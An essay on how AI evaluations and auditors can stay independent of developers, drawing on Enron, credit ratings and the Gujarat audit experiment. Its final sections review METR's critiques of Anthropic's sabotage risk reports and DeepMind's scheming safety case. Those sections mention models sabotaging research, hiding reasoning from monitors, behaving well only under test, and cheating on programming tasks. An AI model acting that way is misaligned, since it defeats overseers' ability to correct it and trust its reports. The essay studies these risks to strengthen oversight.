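AI developers can't simply copy the rules for drug trials, because a drug company has to show that its product has an effect, while an AI developer usually wants to show that its model lacks one. A small or careless study can miss a real effect, which tends to hurt the drug company but help the AI developer.

In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. It gave 50 biology experts and 50 students research tasks, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI fairly described the result as inconclusive, because with 25 experts in each condition, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about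 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. A less careful author could have reported that GPT-4 gave no significant help.

Disinterested researchers also mistake inconclusive results for evidence of no effect. In the 1970s, independent evaluators in Kansas City varied the number of police patrols across 15 areas and reported that patrols had no effect on crime. Sherman and Strang say the data showed substantial effects on robbery that the experiment was too small to confirm. They say the finding misled the field for almost two decades, until a larger trial in 110 high-crime places reached the opposite conclusion.

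In 2008, after concerns that a diabetes drug caused heart attacks, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in heart risk. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to be below 1.8, meaning that the data were hard to reconcile with an increase of 80% or more. If the upper end was still above 1.3, the company normally had to run a further trial after approval. A small trial produces a wide interval and fails this requirement, so the company has a reason to run a large one. An AI developer could similarly state how large an increase in an attacker's chance of success its test must rule out, and treat the model as dangerous until a large enough test has ruled it out.

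### Adversarial collaboration

Registration holds researchers to a plan, but they still write it themselves. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the term "adversarial collaboration" for a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree. They agree beforehand on the method and on which results would support each side, often with the help of a neutral referee, and publish jointly whatever they find. Each side has a reason to close loopholes the other might use.

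Kahneman took part in an adversarial collaboration himself. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that everyday happiness stops rising with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and found in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. Kahneman's original questions did not distinguish well between happy and very happy people. Neither had found this alone, although each had strong reasons to look for faults in the other's work.

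Many of these projects end with both sides holding roughly their original views. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, brought together 11 people worried about catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1%. No experiment could settle their dispute, because it was about the distant future. The method is much better suited to a disagreement that an experiment can test, such as whether a particular model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. However, the developer has more power than an outside assessor, who can't insist on a joint design if the developer can withdraw access to the model.

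### What AI evaluations have borrowed

By 2026 AI developers had adopted parts of this system, mostly by choice. The closest equivalent of a registered protocol is a published safety policy that names dangerous capabilities before the company tests a new model for them. Such policies limit a developer's freedom to decide afterwards which dangers matter, but Anthropic, for example, can amend its own. Naming a capability also leaves open which tasks the company will use, how hard it will try to elicit the capability, and what score will count as a pass. The proposed *Evaluation Cards* template would cover some of this, but authors would fill it in after the tests.

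Evaluators who work inside a developer, as Accenture's staff were due to do at Anthropic, could see test results as they arrive, which is part of a monitoring committee's job. To do the rest of that job, they would need written rules, agreed before testing starts, on which results oblige them to recommend a halt. Outsiders also still need the developer's consent to repeat an analysis, as in METR's study of Anthropic's research pace. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds the data.

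Registration would be the easiest practice to copy in full. Before testing a new model, a developer could deposit a plan with an outside body that states the tasks, the number of attempts, how hard it will try to draw out the model's abilities and the increase in risk it intends to rule out. If a plan had to stay secret, as one on biological weapons might, the body could seal it and publish only its date and a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. AI developers test many versions of a model during training, so the plan would also have to say which versions count, and the developer would have to log the rest. Blind grading would be almost as easy, because the people who score ambiguous results don't need to know whose model produced them.

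## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A registered test plan is most useful if someone is willing to report when the developer departs from it. An assessor the developer hired and can replace next year has a financial reason to play down a departure, even if the contract doesn't mention the verdict.

Suppose an assessor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a client that normally renews the contract nine times out of ten. Each renewal is worth $5 million in expected profit, counting the renewals that may follow it, so when the assessor signs this year's report, its expected future profit from the client is $4.5 million. If an unfavourable verdict cuts the chance of the next renewal to one half, that falls to $2.5 million. The verdict costs the assessor $2 million, or four years' profit, although this year's fee is the same either way.

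A client's power to choose and replace its assessor can do more damage to the assessor's independence than the client's payment does. Banning fees that depend on the verdict would still leave the assessor at risk of losing future work after an unfavourable verdict. That risk would disappear if someone else appointed the assessor for a fixed term, even if the client still paid the same fee.

Auditors also have a reason not to favor the clients who pay them, since nobody pays for the approval of an auditor known to approve everything. The economist Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that big audit firms are more trustworthy for this reason. A firm with thousands of clients gains little by pleasing one of them and could lose all the others in a scandal.

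### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, fitted DeAngelo's description. In 2000 it earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and $27 million for other services. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was a huge client for the Houston office and for the partner in charge of the account, whose career depended on it.

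Andersen also advised Enron on some of the partnerships that Enron used to keep debt out of its accounts, and then audited those accounts. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. According to a memo on the meeting, Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the account. Carl Bass, an in-house specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen.

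Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Andersen's clients then deserted it and the firm collapsed. DeAngelo was right that a scandal could destroy a firm, but that threat had not protected Enron's shareholders. The partners who made the decisions were certain to lose fees if they objected and only risked a scandal if they did not. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accountancy firms because so few are left. He contrasts Andersen's fate with that of the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, who had to pay a $745,000 fine.

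Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bans auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal audit. Lead partners must leave an account after five years. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit at the firm within the past year. The act moved the power to hire, pay and oversee the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. A levy on listed companies pays for most of the PCAOB's work.

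The audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. Congress considered requiring companies to change audit firms regularly but only ordered a study, and the agency that conducted it did not recommend the requirement.

It is uncertain whether Congress banned the most harmful practice. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between how much auditors earned from consulting and their willingness to warn that a client might fail. There is better evidence for the PCAOB's inspections. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some of these auditors worked in countries that refused to admit the inspectors. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

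### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until the 1970s they mostly sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P made the change. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, but rose to match once S&P charged them too. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had weaker finances, where S&P had the most to gain from a generous rating.

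In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. An agency typically received most of its fee only if the bank used its rating. According to Scholl, this meant that a bank could go to a more compliant competitor if an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved AAA, the highest grade.

Economists call this ratings shopping, and it misleads investors even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed that when agencies make random errors, an issuer that publishes only its best rating will on average publish one that is too high. The problem is worse for more complex products, because agencies disagree more about them. A developer could do the same with assessors. The disinterested assessor in the earlier example passes 20% of unsafe models. If a developer quietly consulted three such assessors,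 at least one would pass an unsafe model 49% of the time.

Two studies of the crisis disagree about how much issuers shopped for ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had hidden the less flattering opinions. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found the reverse for AAA-rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage other debts. Those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. They concluded that the agencies had catered to issuers by adjusting their own results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. In an earlier study of 916 CDOs, Griffin and Tang found that a leading agency had often awarded more AAA ratings than its own model supported.

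If the main problem is that AI developers shop for favourable opinions, publishing every opinion a developer has sought would fix much of it. Publication would help less if assessors cater to developers, because all the opinions may then be too favourable, and a second opinion would add little. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings of ordinary corporate bonds became less accurate as a third rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, so competition among assessors may make catering worse.

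In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the three main credit rating agencies to charge for initial reviews of mortgage securities whether or not the bank used the rating. Legal penalties came years after the agencies had earned their fees. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most of the bias is unconscious, whereas accounts of Enron and the rating agencies tend to be about people who knew better. In their view, an auditor accepts one debatable treatment of a loss, then a slightly more debatable one the next year, sincerely persuaded by the client's argument each time, and rarely decides to sell an opinion. They call this gradual process moral seduction.

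The argument rests on psychological research showing that people reach convenient conclusions without realising it. In one of the more direct tests, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) gave 139 professional auditors several ambiguous accounting cases. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The auditors who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to judge that its accounts followed the rules, even though no money changed hands. Murrie's forensic experts responded similarly to an imaginary client.

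If Moore and colleagues are right, heavier penalties for fraud will do little, because auditors who believe their own opinions don't think the penalties apply to them. Disclosure and ethics training have the same weakness. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore instead proposed removing the incentive, with fixed contracts during which the client could not dismiss the auditor and bans on auditors selling other services to clients or taking jobs with them.

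The theory is hardest to apply when the auditor reports a measurement. Accountants can sincerely come to believe in a generous valuation, but it is much harder to misread a gauge in the client's favour year after year without knowing it. AI assessors both take measurements and interpret them. They might honestly report how many tasks a model completed and still gradually adopt the developer's view of what the number means.

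### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. The plant chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

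They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new system. The others carried on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say in the choice;
- auditors received a flat fee from a central pool;
- technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements;
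- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks more closely earned more.

Audits under the old system were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit, which would not have happened if they had measured the pollution honestly. Even if every violation they reported was real, a clean report lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to about 56%.

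Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Independent teams later measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that emissions were also about 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The experiment changed only how likely the regulator was to receive a true report, while the limits and penalties stayed the same.

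The measures were introduced together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment may have caused most of the effect by removing auditors' fear of losing the client, or the back-checks may have caused most of it by making lies easy to catch. A government that copied only the central pool might get much less than the full effect.

The Gujarat results do not transfer directly to AI. A regulator can check a pollution audit by sending a second team to measure the same chimney and expecting a similar reading, and it can force the plant to let the team in. Back-checking an AI assessment requires the same version of the model, the same tools and a comparable amount of time, all of which the developer controls. Random assignment also requires several competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had many firms that could sample air and water, but only a handful of groups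 can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

The bias in Gujarat looks deliberate, so the experiment does not test Moore and colleagues' theory. It does support their remedy, because it changed the auditors' incentives rather than relying on appeals to their conscience.

### How AI assessors fund themselves

METR, the Berkeley nonprofit, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, have reached opposite conclusions about payment.

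METR is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no gifts that their employees make or direct. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep its findings accurate. However, it relies on free use of developers' models for both engineering and evaluations.

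Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like established ones, and that evaluators should earn a fair return until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome. It takes no grants or investments outside its contracts from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it removes staff with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluations.

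Under Apollo's policy, developers pay the full price for a defined piece of work, so Apollo's staff are less likely to feel they owe a favour than if developers donated computing. Fees can also grow with demand, while philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small for the job, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). But Apollo has to win its next contract from the same few companies, and its rule against contingent pay does not address the $2 million problem described above.

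METR could still pay its staff after publishing a harsh report. The report would hurt it only if the developer stopped cooperating, a risk that Apollo also faces. However, donors who give money to reduce catastrophic risks from AI may prefer an organisation that finds some, so METR's funding could bias it towards finding risks. On balance, a reader has less reason to discount a reassuring verdict from METR than from Apollo, but more reason to discount an alarming one.

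Brundage and colleagues want rules for the whole field so that readers don't have to judge each assessor's independence themselves. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, including any shares in a developer. Such shareholdings are common because assessors recruit from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave those companies often can't sell their shares for some time. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between industry and auditing in either direction would face a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

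Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would carry out or certify such audits co-wrote the paper. They stand to benefit from more audits, although the rules they propose would restrict their own employers.

Consulting and other non-audit work is also a current concern. Accenture's agreement to promote Anthropic's tools is the kind of business relationship that American securities rules generally forbid between a financial auditor and its client.

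### What the new laws and pledges require

California enacted two linked laws in September 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (text from CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of what a model can do may often fall outside the definition.

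Registered auditors can't audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. They also can't evaluate systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run, which rules out much of what Andersen did at Enron. People can't join the audit team if, in the past 12 months, they worked for the client and had material responsibility for the matter under audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's code instead of these rules.

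Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply for one as soon as the audit ends.

The second law lets the state designate auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but developers do not have to use one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the responsible agency must publish its criteria by January 2028. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but no payment that depends on the result. It should not depend on the company for its operations or management. That clause does not mention financial dependence, although IVOs must manage their conflicts of interest and report changes in their funding each year.

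An IVO that earned 90% of its income from one developer could apparently meet these terms. IESBA's code for accountants requires safeguards once a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. AI assessors would find it hard to stay below that threshold. Even an assessor that earned all its fees in equal shares from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get about 17% from each.

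Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, is the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer must hire the auditor itself. Developers covered by the act therefore can't avoid an audit, but they can look for a lenient auditor, as factories in Gujarat did.

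The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to find their own evaluators. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions that include one for developers that look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer still. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories promise independent outside assessments without defining independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor appointed by government and no single testing method. Each company must have an independent board committee oversee the controls and receive the auditor's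 reports. Audit committees under Sarbanes-Oxley have a similar role, but they also hire the auditor and set its pay.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a legal definition of independence. Developers would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest among the individual reviewers, but they would still choose the evaluator. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reproduces the proposal.

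### Licensed private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs see them as a substitute for a conventional regulator. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". In her model, the government sets a safety level and licenses private organisations, which compete to certify that developers reach it. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, has turned a similar proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation.

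The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the reasoning. Legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and any rules they set in advance will soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. A government without the staff to examine every model may still be able to examine a few verifiers and withdraw the licences of bad ones.

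The institute objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifier. Scholl makes the same point with the rating agencies, which also had government approval. He expects verifiers to apply the lowest standard the government allows and to compete on speed and cost. Customers might not object to low standards, because much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who neither made it nor bought it. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire inspections because a fire could injure the buyer.

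Competition improves quality only if the customer wants quality and can recognise it. The studies of credit ratings suggest that when the customer wants a favourable verdict, competition leads to more favourable verdicts. Losing its licence is a real threat to a verifier, but if the danger rarely materialises, it may take years for anyone to discover that the verifier wrongly cleared a model.

A lenient certificate is more valuable to a developer when certification brings legal protection. Early versions of SB 813 gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over harm their systems caused, and a later version created only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The enacted law drops both, and a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. This makes a lenient certificate less valuable, but it also gives developers less reason to seek certification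 at all.

The institute describes a pilot in Connecticut under which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Reporting to the government is better than reporting only to the client, as long as the client can't dismiss an IVO for what it reports.

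### Insurers, pooled funds and public bodies

The institute would make developers buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a reason to assess a model's risk accurately, because an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the resulting claims, while overestimating it means losing the customer to a rival with a lower price. The idea has a long history with industrial machinery. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

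Insurers can learn from boiler explosions because they happen often and one at a time. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen only once and affect many countries. An insurer also cares only about losses up to the limit of its policy. If a policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has almost no reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Even with its own capital at stake, the insurance group AIG promised to cover losses on highly rated mortgage securities, and it needed a government rescue when they failed in the 2008 crisis. Insurance is more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as data breaches and costly errors, and it works only if the courts hold developers liable for the damage.

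Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors, as the central pool did in Gujarat. Developers might contribute 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, which would have been $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025. A nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move to a different developer after a set period. Contributions would be voluntary, at least at first, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would provide the first money. This is the proposal's weak point, because contributors could threaten to leave if the fund kept sending them strict assessors. A compulsory levy like the one that funds the PCAOB would prevent this.

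Scholl thinks that assigning assessors at random would remove their incentive to develop better methods, since good and bad assessors would get the same amount of work. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to keep that incentive, because in its second year it paid more for accurate readings. A fund could likewise give more work to assessors whose results others had reproduced. Reformers also suggested random assignment for credit ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the regulator never set up the board.

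Public bodies can do the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models with public funding, so it doesn't need developers as customers. But it relies on their cooperation for early access, and the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country. Public bodies also struggle to match the industry's salaries, and a shortage of engineers was one reason the FAA delegated so much certification work to Boeing. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, capacity and agility.

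A government can end an auditor's dependence on the developer without doing all the testing itself. In Gujarat, private firms still did the audits, but a third party assigned and paid them, and a second team checked a sample of the audits. A state that already requires audits, such as Illinois, could appoint the auditor from an approved list, charge the developer a fixed fee and have a public institute repeat some of the tests. This would require far fewer experts than a full regulator, but the state would need a legal right of access to the models.

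## Outside review of a developer's own risk report

Outsiders with no legal right of access can still review a developer's safety argument if the developer cooperates or publishes enough of it. METR, which accepts no money from AI companies, reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk was very low but found faults in Anthropic's argument.

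### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic wanted practice in writing risk reports before its own policy might require them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as quietly spoiling safety research or planting a security hole in code, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

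According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model Claude Opus 4 was below a danger threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation, and had managed to interview one by the time it published its review.

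The checklist exposed an important mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may simply learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who only read the draft would probably have missed the mistake, because it was a factual error about Anthropic's own training, not a flaw in the report's logic.

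METR's main remaining objection was to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or pursuing a misaligned goal, might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version.

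### The Opus 4.6 sabotage review of March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had considered eight routes to catastrophe, and METR agreed with its assessment of five and mostly agreed on the other three.

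METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would have caught a model with bad intentions, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In METR's own work, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of attempts at one set of long programming tasks. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. It also objected that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities beyond a survey of 16 employees.

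After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

Anthropic's private answers resolved or weakened some of METR's other objections. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks but that staff had done a basic check of those. Partly for this reason, METR downgraded an objection from significant to minor. Readers who can't see the correspondence have to trust METR's judgement that the answers were good enough. In another private answer, Anthropic admitted that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made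 METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR published separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original. Otherwise, readers would see only the corrected argument and might credit Anthropic with care that METR had supplied.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It vetoed neither, but readers can't tell how the possibility of a veto affected what METR wrote. A developer with a veto could also block the less favorable reviews. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants developers' control over future reviews to be limited to removing sensitive information.

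### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

METR's third review, published in May 2026, covered about five pages of Anthropic's February risk report, a section on AI systems that could do research and development without people. Such systems might speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or they might pursue dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be "very low" because it thought the model was far from being able to do all this work.

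Anthropic's evidence was surprisingly thin. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company.

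Three employees answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify their answers. It then reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

For its review, METR received the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of its research pace. In correspondence, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had decided this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.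 METR (2026) classed the miscount as a significant issue.

METR found several other faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 0.1%.
- The survey's title named the danger level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Either could have nudged employees towards a reassuring answer.
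- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. Nobody asked the others whether they had ticked "unlikely" too hastily. An assessor who repeats only the tests that raise an alarm makes a similar mistake.
- Sixteen people are a small sample, and METR doubted that they could judge the question accurately.

METR based that last doubt on its experience with trials of AI programming tools. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. This overestimate is a reason to distrust a survey like Anthropic's, but it does not suggest that employees would underestimate the model.

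Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. The company treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, so a model that couldn't automate AI research presumably couldn't automate dangerous biology either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate progress without fully replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, the danger could arrive before full automation.

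METR suggested adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting employees write any percentage. It also recommended using neutral wording and a larger sample, and reporting how long each person had used the model. As further evidence, Anthropic could track how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and restoring the word "modest". The survey had used that word to describe the software improvements, and omitting it made the result sound stronger than it was. These corrections would make the report's description of the survey more accurate, but they wouldn't make the survey better evidence. METR removed both issues from an updated version of its review and kept its other criticisms of the survey.

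### A true conclusion and a supported one

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. The public had also used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

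The earlier odds calculation shows how a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially puts the chance that Opus 4.6 is dangerous in this way at 5%. If a dangerous model would produce the same survey result 80% as often as a safe one, the survey lowers that estimate only to about 4%. If METR's test results and the months of uneventful use are together a tenth as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one, they lower it further, to about 0.4%. The conclusion is then well supported, but very little of that support comes from Anthropic's survey.

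The difference matters when the developer has to decide about its next model. A survey can't reveal that a new model is more dangerous if it would give much the same result either way. Months of safe public use also can't justify the decision to release a model, because the developer gets that evidence only after releasing it. METR's review appeared about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic had developed a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

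METR's grades can hide this difference. METR called the survey's main faults "significant", meaning that they created real uncertainty but did not change the main conclusion, and called none of them "critical". But it also said that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would probably have called some faults critical if the answers were inadequate. The grades therefore depend partly on what METR already knew, so they don't measure how well Anthropic argued.

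The faults also don't prove that Anthropic was biased. Five of them made the model look safer: the leading wording, the one-sided follow-up, the lowest answer of "<50%", the miscounted reply and the missing word "modest". If honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to help or hurt the developer, all five would help it only about 3% of the time. But most of these mistakes came from the design of one survey, so they were not independent and 3% is too low. METR was also looking for weaknesses in a claim of safety, which gave it less reason to list mistakes that exaggerated the danger.

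A team with no stake in the result could have written the same survey in a hurry. METR had no reason to think that the follow-up messages put strong pressure on employees, although it saw only summaries of them. Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer. A reader can reject the survey as evidence that the risk is "very low" without deciding why Anthropic designed it badly.

### The search for defeaters in Google DeepMind's safety case

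Another team reviewed a developer's safety argument with very little help from the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that Google DeepMind published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and it cited tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

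Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on their draft near the end.

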